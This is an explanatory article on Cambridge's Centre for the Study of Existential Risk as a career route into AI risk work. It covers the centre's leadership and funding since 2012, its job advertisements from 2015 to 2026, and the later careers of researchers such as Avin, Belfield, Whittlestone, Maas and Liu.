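# Research posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as a route into AI risk work

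## The centre, its leaders and its funding since 2012

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at Cambridge University. Its staff study risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, such as engineered viruses, nuclear war and advanced AI, and they advise governments and companies on how to reduce them. Three people proposed the centre in November 2012: Huw Price, who held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair in philosophy; Martin Rees, a cosmologist and the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped create Skype. For almost three years, the work was mostly lectures, grant applications and talks with policymakers. The first recruits arrived in September 2015, which is probably why CSER's job advertisements give 2015 as its founding year.

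Most of the people CSER has hired since then came from outside machine learning. When it was looking for a new director, CSER (2022) described a team of 25 researchers with knowledge of geology, biology, law, politics and philosophy. That makes it an unusual employer for someone with a doctorate in one of those subjects who wants to work on the dangers of AI. How good an employer it is depends much on how long it can keep people, which in turn depends on who has run the centre and where its money came from.

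### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, did much to define the idea. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) refers to risks that "threaten the entire future of humanity". A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one. CSER works on both kinds of risk.

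At Cambridge, a research associate is a postdoctoral researcher, someone with a PhD who is employed to do research. A senior research associate is one grade higher. Neither job normally becomes permanent, as a junior professorship at an American university may. Nearly all are fixed-term posts, usually ending when the grant or gift that funds them runs out. For instance, four research posts that CSER was filling around the start of 2020 depended on a grant that ended in August 2024, according to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*.

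### Why the remit is so wide

CSER has been concerned with AI from the beginning. The founding announcement, which CSER keeps on its site as *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, opens with the mathematician Jack Good's 1965 prediction that people would build an ultra-intelligent machine and that it would be the last invention they needed to make. The founders meant the centre to cover other risks too. Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, listed their concerns as robots that escape human control, nuclear war, plagues designed in laboratories and climate change.

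Price (2013), in *My Route to Existential Risk*, defined the centre's subject as, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault". He also described bringing together Rees and Tallinn, who were already campaigning about technological danger in separate circles. Rees wrote mainly about biotechnology, so a centre for AI alone would have left out much of what one of its founders cared about.

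The founders' second reason for creating the centre was to make the study of extinction risks academically respectable. Serious scientists tended to leave the subject to novelists and cranks, and the University of Cambridge called that neglect a danger in itself when it announced the centre. The founders hoped to correct this by bringing the whole class of risks into an old scientific university. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded two of CSER's large projects, also argued that these risks needed to be studied together as well as individually.

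In practice, CSER's remit has spread beyond risks that people cause. By early 2020 it had four research areas: biological risks, the global environment, AI, and the general management of extreme technological risk. Its best-known papers of 2022 included one on catastrophic climate change and another on huge volcanic eruptions, which are a natural risk. AI researchers at CSER have therefore always had colleagues who work on quite different subjects, and AI has been only one of the centre's priorities.

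### Who has led it

Some online summaries still name Matthew Connelly as director. Connelly left in January 2025, and the full sequence, from Cambridge's own pages and the curriculum vitae of the first executive director, runs like this:

| Period | Leader | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 to 2019 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive Director | Genome evolution |
| In post by November 2015 | Huw Price | Academic Director, half-time | Philosophy |
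| 2019 to 2021 | Catherine Rhodes | Executive Director | International relations, biosecurity |
| After Rhodes, until July 2023 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Interim Director | Genome evolution |
| July 2023 to January 2025 | Matthew Connelly | Director | History |
| From March 2025 | S. M. Amadae | Director | Political science |

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* dates the executive directorship from October 2014 but also lists a management job at FHI until April 2015, so the two overlapped. Ó hÉigeartaigh announced a full-time move to Cambridge in November 2015, in *New positions and recent hires at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. According to the same post, CSER paid for half of Price's time and shared Price with the philosophy faculty. A year later Price was leading the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), the AI research centre that grew out of CSER.

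According to CSER's *Catherine Rhodes*, Rhodes worked at the centre as an academic project manager for three years before her promotion in 2019. The project manager's job combined research, administration and fundraising, and in 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh had called the lack of someone to do it the centre's biggest bottleneck. After Rhodes stepped down in 2021, Ó hÉigeartaigh returned as interim director. He stayed on under Connelly to concentrate on AI governance and safety.

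None of the leaders in the table trained in machine learning. That is mildly encouraging for a reader from philosophy or law, since CSER has never required its leaders to have a technical background. It also means that the centre's direction has moved with its leader's interests, towards biosecurity under Rhodes and, under Connelly, towards the history of how large institutions prepare for disaster.

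### How the centre paid for a director

CSER was first funded by project grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh's curriculum vitae lists £2.9 million for CSER's own projects, the largest grant being £1.8 million for a study of how to manage extreme technological risks, and another £1 million, shared with Oxford, for AI policy. A five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge research charity, covered 2019 to 2024, and philanthropists and foundations matched it. Smaller sums came from donors close to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do most good. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* records over $200,000 from one such donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by June 2022.

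None of this paid for a permanent head. The deputy directorship that CSER created in 2021, when it had about 30 staff, was a three-year post. The search for a full director opened in July 2022, with funding for five years "in the first instance". In its advertisement that October, CSER said it expected further fundraising to lengthen the term, and it listed fundraising among the director's duties, along with securing the centre's "longevity" within the university.

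The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, especially AI, funded the five-year directorship. The institute's grant summary, *University of Cambridge* (2023), records a grant of $1 million. According to the summary, the institute's support over the previous year paid for the full five years, and CSER could not have recruited a director without it. Connelly was a historian at Columbia University rather than an AI specialist, and had worked on state secrecy, pandemics, nuclear weapons and population policy. Rees welcomed the appointment in CSER (2023), hoping for "a major stimulus to CSER's wide-ranging work".

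Connelly stayed for eighteen of the sixty months, and CSER's profile now lists Connelly as vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia. The university next advertised the post on 29 October 2024, on far more modest terms. University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered one year initially, from 13 January 2025, full-time or part-time, and welcomed applicants on secondment (on loan from a job they would return to). But the director still had to provide "visionary leadership", raise funds and secure the centre's future, and now also had to guide its education programmes.

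That last duty may explain why the contract was for only one year. CSER was about to launch a master's degree, with its first students due in October 2025. A one-year contract would let the university see how the degree did before deciding whether to make the directorship permanent.

S. M. Amadae took up the post in March 2025, about two months after Connelly left. Amadae was already a CSER research affiliate and had written about machine learning and nuclear weapons with Shahar Avin, one of the centre's first recruits. On the advertised terms, the first year would have ended in March 2026. Amadae was still director in May 2026, and Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae*, a Cambridge staff page from 2026, gives the same title. The university therefore either extended the appointment or agreed to a longer one at the start. Cambridge's pages give no end date and do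 not describe the post as permanent. A longer biography, Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, describes Amadae as a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki, which would fit a secondment but does not prove one.

### The master's degree and the endowed chair

CSER now has a firmer place in the university than when it began inside Cambridge's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities. In November 2023 it became one of three founding centres of the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), with CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. ITH is part of the School of Arts and Humanities and does teaching as well as research, so CSER could run a degree there.

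The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience is a master's degree, which the university presented as the first full-time postgraduate course anywhere in existential risk studies. It changes the kind of job CSER can offer. The University of Cambridge's 2024 advertisement, *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)*, sought two people to lead the course, design its modules and supervise its students. Assistant professors teach and examine, so the university continues to need them while it has students to teach, but it has no such need for a researcher whose project has finished.

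These are still fixed-term posts, however, and the first two had funds for four years. Early in 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* called the new MPhil "popular" and sought another assistant professor, with funds for only three years, starting by September 2026. The money for all three posts would therefore run out at around the same time, in 2029, unless the university renews it. Whether it does will be a better test of the degree's value to CSER than the degree's early popularity.

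The second development is a gift from Carl Feinberg, an American software entrepreneur and a friend of Rees. It pays for the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk within CSER. The professorship has an endowment, which the university invests so that the returns can fund the post indefinitely. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* puts the endowment at several million dollars and quotes Rees calling it "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University".

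It is fair to call the gift a step. The chair secures one professor, who can represent the subject in the university even after grants end, but it does not pay for research associates. Amadae, the director, called the gift a "springboard" and spoke of finding more support on the same scale, and so also regards the rest of the money as still to be raised. The chair does not seem to have been filled yet. Neither that article nor the University of Cambridge's shorter account of the gift names a professor, and Amadae's current staff page lists only the directorship.

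The basic terms for a postdoctoral applicant are much the same as they were in 2015. The degree and the chair make it more likely that CSER will still exist in ten years, but a research associate's contract will still last only as long as the grant that funds it.

### Research under Amadae, and the place of AI

Amadae works on nuclear war, climate change and collective action, and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. The nuclear work has been the most visible. In May 2026 CSER launched a free online textbook and course on nuclear weapons, which Amadae developed with colleagues at Cambridge and Helsinki. It covers alliances, possible cyber-attacks on warhead facilities and the case for giving the public more say in nuclear policy.

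In this work, AI appears as something that makes other dangers worse. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae points out that leaders facing a nuclear decision may have only about fifteen minutes and might fall back on AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. Amadae is also finishing a book on "computational tyranny", the absorption of social life into digital media. Both are AI risk work in a broad sense, but neither is about keeping a very capable AI system under human control, which is what many people entering the field have in mind.

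Cambridge publishes no figure for AI's share of CSER's programme, but the staff lists give some idea. In January 2025, just before Amadae arrived, CSER's page listed nine research associates and senior research associates among its full-time staff. The 2022 figure of 25 researchers may have included part-timers and assistants, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Avin, who has run AI scenario exercises for policymakers and others, was among the nine. John Burden, who had joined in 2020 to study the risks of artificial general intelligence, and Ó hÉigeartaigh were both listed under "Alumni".

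CSER still works on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a research team on the risks and governance of advanced AI, which the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* describes as a joint programme of CSER and CFI. The 2026 advertisement for CSER's most recent teaching post named four likely areas of expertise: global systems breakdown, disaster risk management, international security, and "future technological developments with transformative potential". An AI specialist could apply under the last of these but would compete with candidates from the other three.

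## What the job advertisements offered and required, 2015 to 2026

CSER has advertised for researchers more than a dozen times since 2015, on terms that varied widely. Some contracts were for one year and others for more than four. In two rounds, applicants could propose almost any subject, while the holder of one recent post had to work through a list of questions agreed with senior staff. The table lists the main posts by closing date, with the funder and pay where CSER or the university gave them.

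| Closed | Post | Backgrounds accepted | Funding and pay | Choice of topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Up to four postdocs on extreme technological risk | Doctorate in any relevant field | Two-year project | Applicant's own proposal |
| November 2015 | Evaluation of extreme risk | Philosophy, economics | Templeton, January 2016 to September 2018 | Set project |
| November 2015 | Extreme risk and the culture of science | Philosophy of science, science studies | Templeton, January 2016 to September 2018 | Set project |
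| September 2018 | Horizon-scanning and foresight | PhD or research experience in a relevant area | To August 2020 | Set project |
| May 2019 | Global justice and catastrophic risk | Any relevant, including professional | Four years, to September 2023 | Own questions within a theme |
| September 2019 | Responsible innovation | Any relevant, including professional | 12 months | Set theme |
| November 2019 | Public policy for global risk | Any relevant, including policy practice | Templeton, to November 2022 | Set tasks |
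| February 2020 | Open round | Any relevant, including professional | To July 2024 | Applicant's own proposal |
| 2022 | AI risk and foresight | Policy, law, international relations, economics, computing, or equivalent experience | No term or pay given | Independent work within the AI:FAR team |
| April 2025 | Teaching associate | Philosophy, law and six other fields | Three years | Mainly teaching |
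| July 2025 | AI and biosecurity | Technical PhD | Private donation, 12 months, £37,174 to £45,413 | Set questions |
| February 2026 | Assistant professor | Relevant PhD and a teaching record | Three years, £47,389 to £59,966 | Own research, plus teaching |
| May 2026 | Evidence Exchange | PhD in policy, social science or similar | UKRI, to July 2029, £37,694 to £46,049 | Set programme |
| August 2026 | Environmental risk | Technical PhD, including economics and anthropology | Grantham Foundation, to September 2028, £37,694 to £46,049 | Own research within a theme |

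### The two rounds of 2015

The spring round came first, while CSER was still deciding what to study. It had three subprojects ready to start: one on the ethics of extreme risks, with the economist Partha Dasgupta; one on horizon-scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new dangers; and one on responsible innovation. Ó hÉigeartaigh told effective altruists that CSER would not necessarily limit itself to these. It would judge candidates mainly on how well they and their proposals fitted its broad aims. *Get paid to do existential risk reduction research*, a notice from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, listed the impacts and safety of AI among the subjects open to proposals, along with biosecurity, geoengineering and biodiversity loss.

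CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher*, the version of the advertisement for philosophers, appeared on 6 April 2015 with a deadline of 24 April. A philosopher who first saw it there had at most eighteen days to submit a research proposal of up to 1,500 words, a writing sample of up to 5,000 words, a curriculum vitae and two references. Besides research, CSER expected its postdocs to write reports for government and industry, organise workshops and help to win the centre's next grants.

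CSER appointed three people from this round: a philosopher of science, a specialist in horizon-scanning, and a decision theorist who was to work on problems connected with long-term AI. So at least one person used the open call to work on AI from outside machine learning.

By the autumn CSER had a large grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a three-year project, Managing Extreme Technological Risk. CSER (2015) announced four posts to carry it out. One was for a project manager, and the other three had fixed subjects. Two of those three suited philosophers so well that CSER advertised them on PhilJobs, a philosophy jobs site.

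CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* described the first of the two, on evaluating extreme risk. The researcher would ask when cost-benefit analysis fails, how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous loss, and what people today owe to future generations. These are standard questions in moral philosophy and decision theory. The advertisement named AI as one example of a dangerous technology, along with nuclear power, bioengineering and geoengineering.

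The other post was about the culture of science. CSER wanted someone to study whether scientists' normal habits make them bad at managing extreme risks, and whether "tweaking" those habits would help. One topic was inductive risk, the problem of how much evidence a scientist should demand when being wrong would do great harm.

In the autumn round, CSER normally expected a PhD but would also consider people with equivalent experience in policy, industry or a think tank. In the spring, it had asked for a doctorate by the start date.

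### Wide-open posts, 2018 to 2020

CSER continued to accept professional experience for the next few years. In 2018, it would take research experience in place of a PhD for the post of *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate*, but applicants had to know horizon-scanning methods already.

The 2019 posts were broader. In its *Call for Applications*, CSER offered four years of funding for work on global justice, on the grounds that inequality makes societies more vulnerable to catastrophes and slower to recover. It promised the researcher "a high degree of independence" and encouragement to pursue their own questions. But it preferred applicants who could produce empirical findings or who came from a field close to policy. A philosopher of justice who met neither preference would have been eligible but probably less likely to be chosen.

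The responsible innovation post had almost the same title as one of the Templeton subprojects of 2015 but lasted only twelve months. CSER listed sociology, geography and philosophy of science among the suitable backgrounds, and suggested that the researcher might spend time in laboratories to learn how technologists work.

CSER advertised a policy post, *Research Associate/Senior Research Associate in Public Policy for Global Risk (Fixed Term)*. Templeton again funded the post, this time through a second project called the Science of Global Risk. The researcher would draft proposals, test them with officials and companies, and look for points in the policy process where CSER's staff could help. CSER valued the ability to do this varied work over any particular discipline, and it welcomed applicants from practical policy jobs. It recruited for a companion post in communication and outreach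 on the same timetable.

The open round of February 2020 was the best offer to a non-technical applicant in any of these advertisements. CSER accepted applications from people in any relevant field with a PhD or comparable experience, and asked for a two-page proposal. The funding lasted until 31 July 2024. CSER's *Research Associate/Senior Research Associate* listed possible topics for the round and included AI twice, once for its effects on nuclear, biological and cyber security, and once as a technology whose future course a researcher might map. Applicants could also propose other topics.

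### The AI posts of 2022

Among the advertisements considered here, the first for a post specifically about AI came in early 2022. *FLI February 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) described a senior research associate's job in the AI:FAR team, exploring risk scenarios, forecasting AI progress and recommending safer governance. It required postdoctoral experience or the equivalent, so most people fresh from a doctorate would not have qualified.

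CSER later advertised a more junior post, *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*, almost certainly in the summer or autumn of 2022. The advertisement is undated, but its vacancy number, 36602, falls between those of two other Cambridge advertisements. C2D3's *Future Roads Fellow (Fixed Term)*, number 35776, closed on 30 September 2022, and the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate in Computational Pathology and Multi-omic Data Integration*, number 38078, closed on 5 December 2022. Cambridge's vacancy numbers rise over time, from about 8,300 in autumn 2015 to 21117 in spring 2019 and 55183 in April 2026.

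This advertisement best fitted a lawyer or policy researcher who wanted to work on AI. CSER listed public policy, law, international relations and economics as suitable PhD subjects, along with computer science and machine learning. It would also accept someone without a PhD who had done in-depth research in government, industry or a non-profit. The one technical condition was "the ability and motivation to engage with the technical aspects of AI". That seems to mean being able to follow technical research, since CSER could hardly have expected a lawyer to have done any. The researcher would help to identify neglected dangers, such as malicious uses of AI, and develop ways to think through AI's long-term effects.

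### Teaching, technical doctorates and policy work since 2024

The newer posts are narrower. CSER's master's degree created a demand for teachers, and in September 2024 the University of Cambridge advertised two assistant professorships at £45,585 to £57,696 (*Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2*, 2024). The next such post, in December 2025, offered £47,389 to £59,966. The university wanted evidence of excellent teaching, including lecturing and course design, as well as research with international potential. Few people have all that straight after a PhD. The university's *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*, which listed philosophy and law first among its disciplines, was a more realistic first job, but the successful applicant would spend much of their time preparing materials, supervising students and marking.

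In summer 2025 CSER recruited for two jobs that involved AI. University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2025) was for a study of how AI might change biological risk, deliberately or accidentally, and why some advances had worried people more than others. A donor had funded new work on that question. The university wanted a PhD in a "relevant technical discipline", such as biology, computer science, engineering, population health or modelling, and an interest in policy. Lawyers had been welcome to apply in 2022, but this job put technical training first.

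The other job was a part-time research assistantship with the director, Amadae, on Amadae's own subjects of AI and nuclear security. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)* required only a first degree or a master's, in subjects that could include international law and philosophy of science. It was an easier way in, but poorly paid. CSER (2025) gave the salary as £32,546 to £35,116. If that was the full-time rate, as is usual, someone working the advertised 22.2 hours a week would have earned roughly £19,500 to £21,100.

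CSER does not seem to have advertised a research post mainly about AI since then. The job it advertised in April 2026 is in the Evidence Exchange, a programme to help officials find and use academic research, funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body. University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) offered the associate's salary to people with a PhD and £31,236 to £35,608 to those still waiting for theirs. The fuller job description, University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026), said much of the work would be with local and regional authorities. It required experience of dealing with policymakers or public bodies and of involving outsiders in research. Knowledge of AI's effects on society was one of several kinds of expertise about risk and technology that it listed as desirable but did not require.

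Two months later CSER was recruiting again, this time for environmental research rather than AI and biosecurity. University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) again required a "technical" PhD, but used the word broadly enough to include economics and anthropology. The researcher would have more freedom than in the earlier post, with independent research and a chance to develop an agenda beyond their own specialism.

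### How long the money lasted, and for whom

For many of these posts, CSER stated when the funding would end, so a later start meant a shorter contract. The autumn 2015 posts offered 33 months to someone who started on 1 January 2016, and less to anyone who needed until the summer to finish a thesis or move country. Contracts in the same round also ended together, so colleagues would have had to look for work at the same time if CSER had found no new money.

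The pay range for research associates rose only about 1.4% between summer 2025 and summer 2026. An assistant professor starts roughly £10,000 higher than a research associate, which is a good reason to build up a teaching record during a doctorate. CSER's *Hiring Senior Research Associate* (2018) advertised a three-year post for a programme manager, at senior research associate level, with a salary of £39,992 to £50,618 and a central role in leading the research team.

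Researchers could stay beyond the advertised term. CSER usually offered funding "in the first instance", which left room for renewal, and Shahar Avin, whom it hired in 2015 through the two-year project, was still on the staff in January 2025. The advertisements do not show how often researchers stayed on, how many people applied, or whom the panels preferred. For instance, CSER invited both philosophers and economists to apply for the evaluation post, but that does not show whether they had equal chances.

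### One philosopher, five advertisements

Suppose that when each of five advertisements appeared, someone had just finished a PhD in moral philosophy, had taught some undergraduate classes, and had no training in machine learning.

The evaluation post of autumn 2015 would have been close to ideal for a philosopher. The subject was moral philosophy, CSER named the discipline in the advertisement, and the job could have lasted 33 months. AI would have been one case among several, unless the philosopher chose to give it more attention.

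In February 2020 the same person could have applied with a proposal on a question such as how governments should act when experts disagree about the danger from AI. The proposal had to deal directly with catastrophic risk, so a lightly adapted thesis chapter would not have been enough. Someone who started that April would have had funding for 52 months, the longest of the five.

It is less clear whether a philosopher was eligible for the 2022 post in AI risk and foresight. Philosophy was not on the list of subjects, but CSER introduced the list with "such as", so a philosopher who had read seriously about AI could have argued that they were eligible, which a lawyer would not have needed to do. CSER did not say how long the contract was.

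The philosopher had the right discipline for the April 2025 teaching job, which would have provided three years of work, but might not have had the right experience. The university wanted someone who had both developed and delivered teaching, including lectures, so having only led discussion classes might not have been enough.

The AI and biosecurity post, which closed that July, was the only one of the five to state both a focus on AI and a salary. This philosopher would almost certainly have been ineligible for it. A specialist in formal modelling might just have been able to argue that the work counted as technical, but a moral philosopher could not have. The post also lasted only twelve months.

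## Where former researchers went

In January 2025, CSER's staff page listed 29 alumni, of whom 20 had been research associates or senior research associates, six research assistants, two executive directors and one a programme manager. Fourteen of the 20 former associates were still research affiliates of the centre, though this role is not a job.

Employers' pages confirm where three of the 20 went. Jess Whittlestone and Matthijs Maas joined organisations that work on AI policy, and Yang Liu eventually took a university post in Hong Kong. The pages confirm no moves into government, AI companies or work on other risks. The tally leaves out the other 17, who may still be in research. Some would be easy to add, such as John Burden, who went on working on AI at Cambridge. The tally doesn't show what share of CSER's researchers go into AI policy, since Whittlestone and Maas are in it because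 they are known for their work on AI.

Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield also built careers in AI governance at CSER, but they are not among the 20 because the centre still listed them as staff. The table shows all five careers.

| Person | Training | Before Cambridge | Post at CSER | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | PhD in history and philosophy of science | Google | Researcher from 2015, later senior research associate | Secondment to the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 |
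| Haydn Belfield | Degree in philosophy, politics and economics; master's in politics | Parliament and policy research | Academic project manager from 2017 | Research fellow at CFI |
| Jess Whittlestone | PhD in behavioural science | Behavioural Insights Team | Senior research associate | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2022 |
| Matthijs Maas | PhD in law | Security think tank, Dutch embassy | Research associate | Legal Priorities Project, then listed at the Institute for Law & AI |
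| Yang Liu | PhD in philosophy | Columbia University | Research associate from 2015 | CFI and Cambridge's philosophy faculty, then Hong Kong |

### Avin and Belfield

Avin's doctoral thesis was about how governments should divide public money among scientific research projects. According to CSER, Avin had also worked as a software engineer at a large company and at start-ups in Israel and Cambridge. That is more technical experience than most philosophers have, but it was not in AI safety. In autumn 2015, CSER reported that Avin, who had recently joined, was still developing several possible projects and would choose among them after visiting FHI.

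Avin was co-lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how to predict and prevent harmful uses of AI. Its 26 authors included four from CSER and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. A second report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), examined how AI developers could let outsiders verify their claims about their systems. The University of Cambridge calls both reports influential and names Avin as co-lead author of each. In 2021 Avin was first author of a follow-up article in the journal *Science*.

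These reports are good evidence that someone from philosophy could do prominent AI work at CSER, but weaker evidence of what any one person contributed, since the second had more than 50 authors. Avin was a lead author, which counts for more than being one name among 50 and probably made him known to people in AI companies and government whom a philosopher would not normally meet.

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced grants for research on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks. CSER reported that Avin would lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Avin took the government job on secondment, without resigning from CSER, after more than eight years there.

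Belfield came by a different route, without a doctorate. In an interview with CSER, Belfield described working for a charity in the effective altruism movement and then for several Labour MPs, on campaigns that mostly went "pretty disastrously". Belfield then took a part-time research job at Oxford and helped write a report on existential risk and diplomacy for the Finnish government. In 2016, CSER advertised for a project manager with experience of policy, fundraising and research, and Belfield had some of each.

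The job left time for a good deal of research. After five years Belfield had more than 30 publications, according to CSER. The University of Oxford's later profile, *Haydn Belfield*, puts the total at more than 50, mostly on AI and security, and identifies both Belfield and Avin as lead authors of the 2020 report. Belfield was meanwhile studying for a doctorate at Oxford on why some arms control agreements work better than others, and on what people trying to govern AI could learn from the history of nuclear, biological and cyber weapons.

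A later paper shows that this training could apply directly to AI policy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to monitor how countries regulate the most advanced AI. Countries without certified regulation would not be allowed to import the best AI chips. Belfield thought this could work because few companies make what AI developers need. Each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield needed to know about both treaties and chips to write the proposal, but did not need to have built an AI system.

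Belfield gave CFI as an affiliation on the paper in September 2024, and the University of Cambridge profile *Haydn Belfield* also lists a research fellowship there. Belfield may since have moved to Google DeepMind, which would make this the only one of the five careers to lead to an AI company. But the Cambridge and Oxford profiles do not mention a job there, so it is safer to treat the move as unconfirmed.

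### Whittlestone, Maas and Liu

Whittlestone did not enter the field through a CSER post, despite often being described as a former CSER researcher. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), Whittlestone recalled becoming interested in AI while working part-time, during a doctorate, for the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy. Some of that work was advising government departments on machine learning, which officials were keen to use without really understanding what it could do. Whittlestone later got a postdoctoral job in AI policy that CFI had advertised in early 2018, and then worked across CFI and CSER.

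At CSER, Whittlestone studied how AI could cause extreme harm without becoming more intelligent than people, and which uses of existing research might reach the market within five to ten years. Whittlestone also became deputy director of the AI:FAR team. In December 2021, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks, announced that Whittlestone would become its head of AI policy in March, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the notice. CLTR said the job would involve developing policy recommendations and promoting them to senior officials.

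CLTR's two founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, already knew Whittlestone's work. They had written *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, with co-authors including Whittlestone and Belfield. This is probably the clearest example in these careers of how a Cambridge post could help someone get the next job. The post gave Whittlestone time to write with people outside the university, two of whom were later hiring.

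Whittlestone was still at CLTR when TIME published a profile in 2023, and was spending much of the week advising British officials on the technical details behind AI policy. The government was soon to host its first AI summit. Whittlestone told the magazine that extreme risks were now getting so much attention that other harms, such as inequality and the concentration of power, might be neglected.

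Maas is the best example for a lawyer considering this route. Before Cambridge, Maas had earned a doctorate in law and a master's degree in international relations, and had worked at the Dutch embassy in Beirut and at HCSS, a security think tank in The Hague, according to HCSS. At CSER, Maas belonged to the AI:FAR team and studied how international rules could keep up with dangerous technology. According to CSER's page *Matthijs Maas*, this work included the risk that military AI would contribute to a global catastrophe, and AI's effects on international law.

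Maas also helped to write a proposal for the international governance of AI with Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. According to CSER's profile, Maas next became head of AI research at the Legal Priorities Project. Maas is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), working on almost the same subject as at CSER. LawAI's page on Maas lists a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025, and a report from May 2026.

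Liu's career stayed closest to ordinary academic philosophy. CSER hired Liu to work on problems in decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) that bear on long-term AI. It also hoped Liu would connect academic philosophers with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit working on similar problems outside universities. Templeton's grant for extreme technological risk paid for the work, according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge.

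One result was a series of conferences on decision theory and AI, which Liu co-founded. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also lists a 2021 editorial Liu wrote for the philosophy journal *Synthese*, "Decision theory and the future of AI". Liu's other publications were often further from AI. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2017 paper on Gottlob Frege's logic and a 2018 paper that offers a simpler version of Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Savage had shown how to work out a rational person's beliefs and values from their choices. The 2018 paper is mainly a contribution to philosophy, though a better version of Savage's theory might one day help someone trying to understand an AI's decisions.

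After CSER, Liu became a senior research fellow at CFI and in Cambridge's philosophy faculty. Liu moved to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in September 2022 as a research assistant professor and a junior fellow of its institute for advanced study, according to HKUST's *Dr. LIU Yang*. The institute now describes Liu as a former fellow. HKUST's humanities division still listed the professorship in early 2025, but it is unclear whether Liu holds it today.

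### Careers outside AI

Adrian Currie and Luke Kemp are among the 17 former researchers whose later employers are not in the tally, but their work at Cambridge is a useful correction to the picture given by the five careers above.

Currie is a philosopher of science. CSER's list of Avin's publications includes two papers that Currie and Avin wrote with biologists and others on how brains and behaviour evolve. One was about what scientists could learn about animals' abilities by looking beyond overall brain size. This has no obvious connection with extinction or AI, which suggests that CSER's early philosophers could continue with their own academic interests. That freedom would have helped someone who wanted a university career in philosophy, but a person hoping to move quickly into AI policy might have been better off with a narrower job.

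Kemp works on the collapse of societies. In early 2020 CSER reported that a summer visitor, Nathaniel Cooke, had contributed substantially to Kemp's "Rise and Fall" database. But Kemp was also first author on the proposal for international AI governance that Maas and Belfield helped to write. A researcher hired for another subject could therefore do some AI work at CSER, and a count that put each person in a single category would miss that work.

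CSER's first three recruits, Avin, Liu and Bonnie Wintle, give a slightly fairer picture than a list of well-known names, because they were hired together, before anyone knew how they would do. Avin moved into AI governance and stayed at CSER. Liu remained in philosophy and worked partly on AI. Wintle came from a research centre on biosecurity risk to lead CSER's work on horizon-scanning, and was among the alumni by 2025. Only one of the three is known to have gone on to a career mainly in AI policy, and three people are far too few to estimate a rate.

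### Would they have succeeded anyway?

Most of these people had strong records before they came to Cambridge. Liu had a doctorate from Columbia, and Wintle had helped develop automated horizon-scanning tools with funding from an American intelligence research agency. Maas had worked in diplomacy and Belfield in Parliament. Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked effective altruists in 2015 for helping CSER to attract "an exceptionally strong field". Some of the people CSER turned down that year must also have been very good, and they do not appear on any alumni page. If many of them found equally good jobs in AI governance, the CSER post made less difference than it seems from the alumni's successful careers.

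Timing also matters, because AI policy jobs multiplied after 2022 as governments set up new bodies to deal with advanced AI. The UK AI Safety Institute did not exist when Avin joined CSER. By September 2024, Belfield listed similar institutes in ten countries, including Britain, along with an EU office. A capable researcher with some knowledge of AI would have had better job prospects in 2024 than in 2018, whether or not they had worked at CSER. The growth in jobs after 2022 cannot explain every case, since CLTR had hired Whittlestone by the end of 2021.

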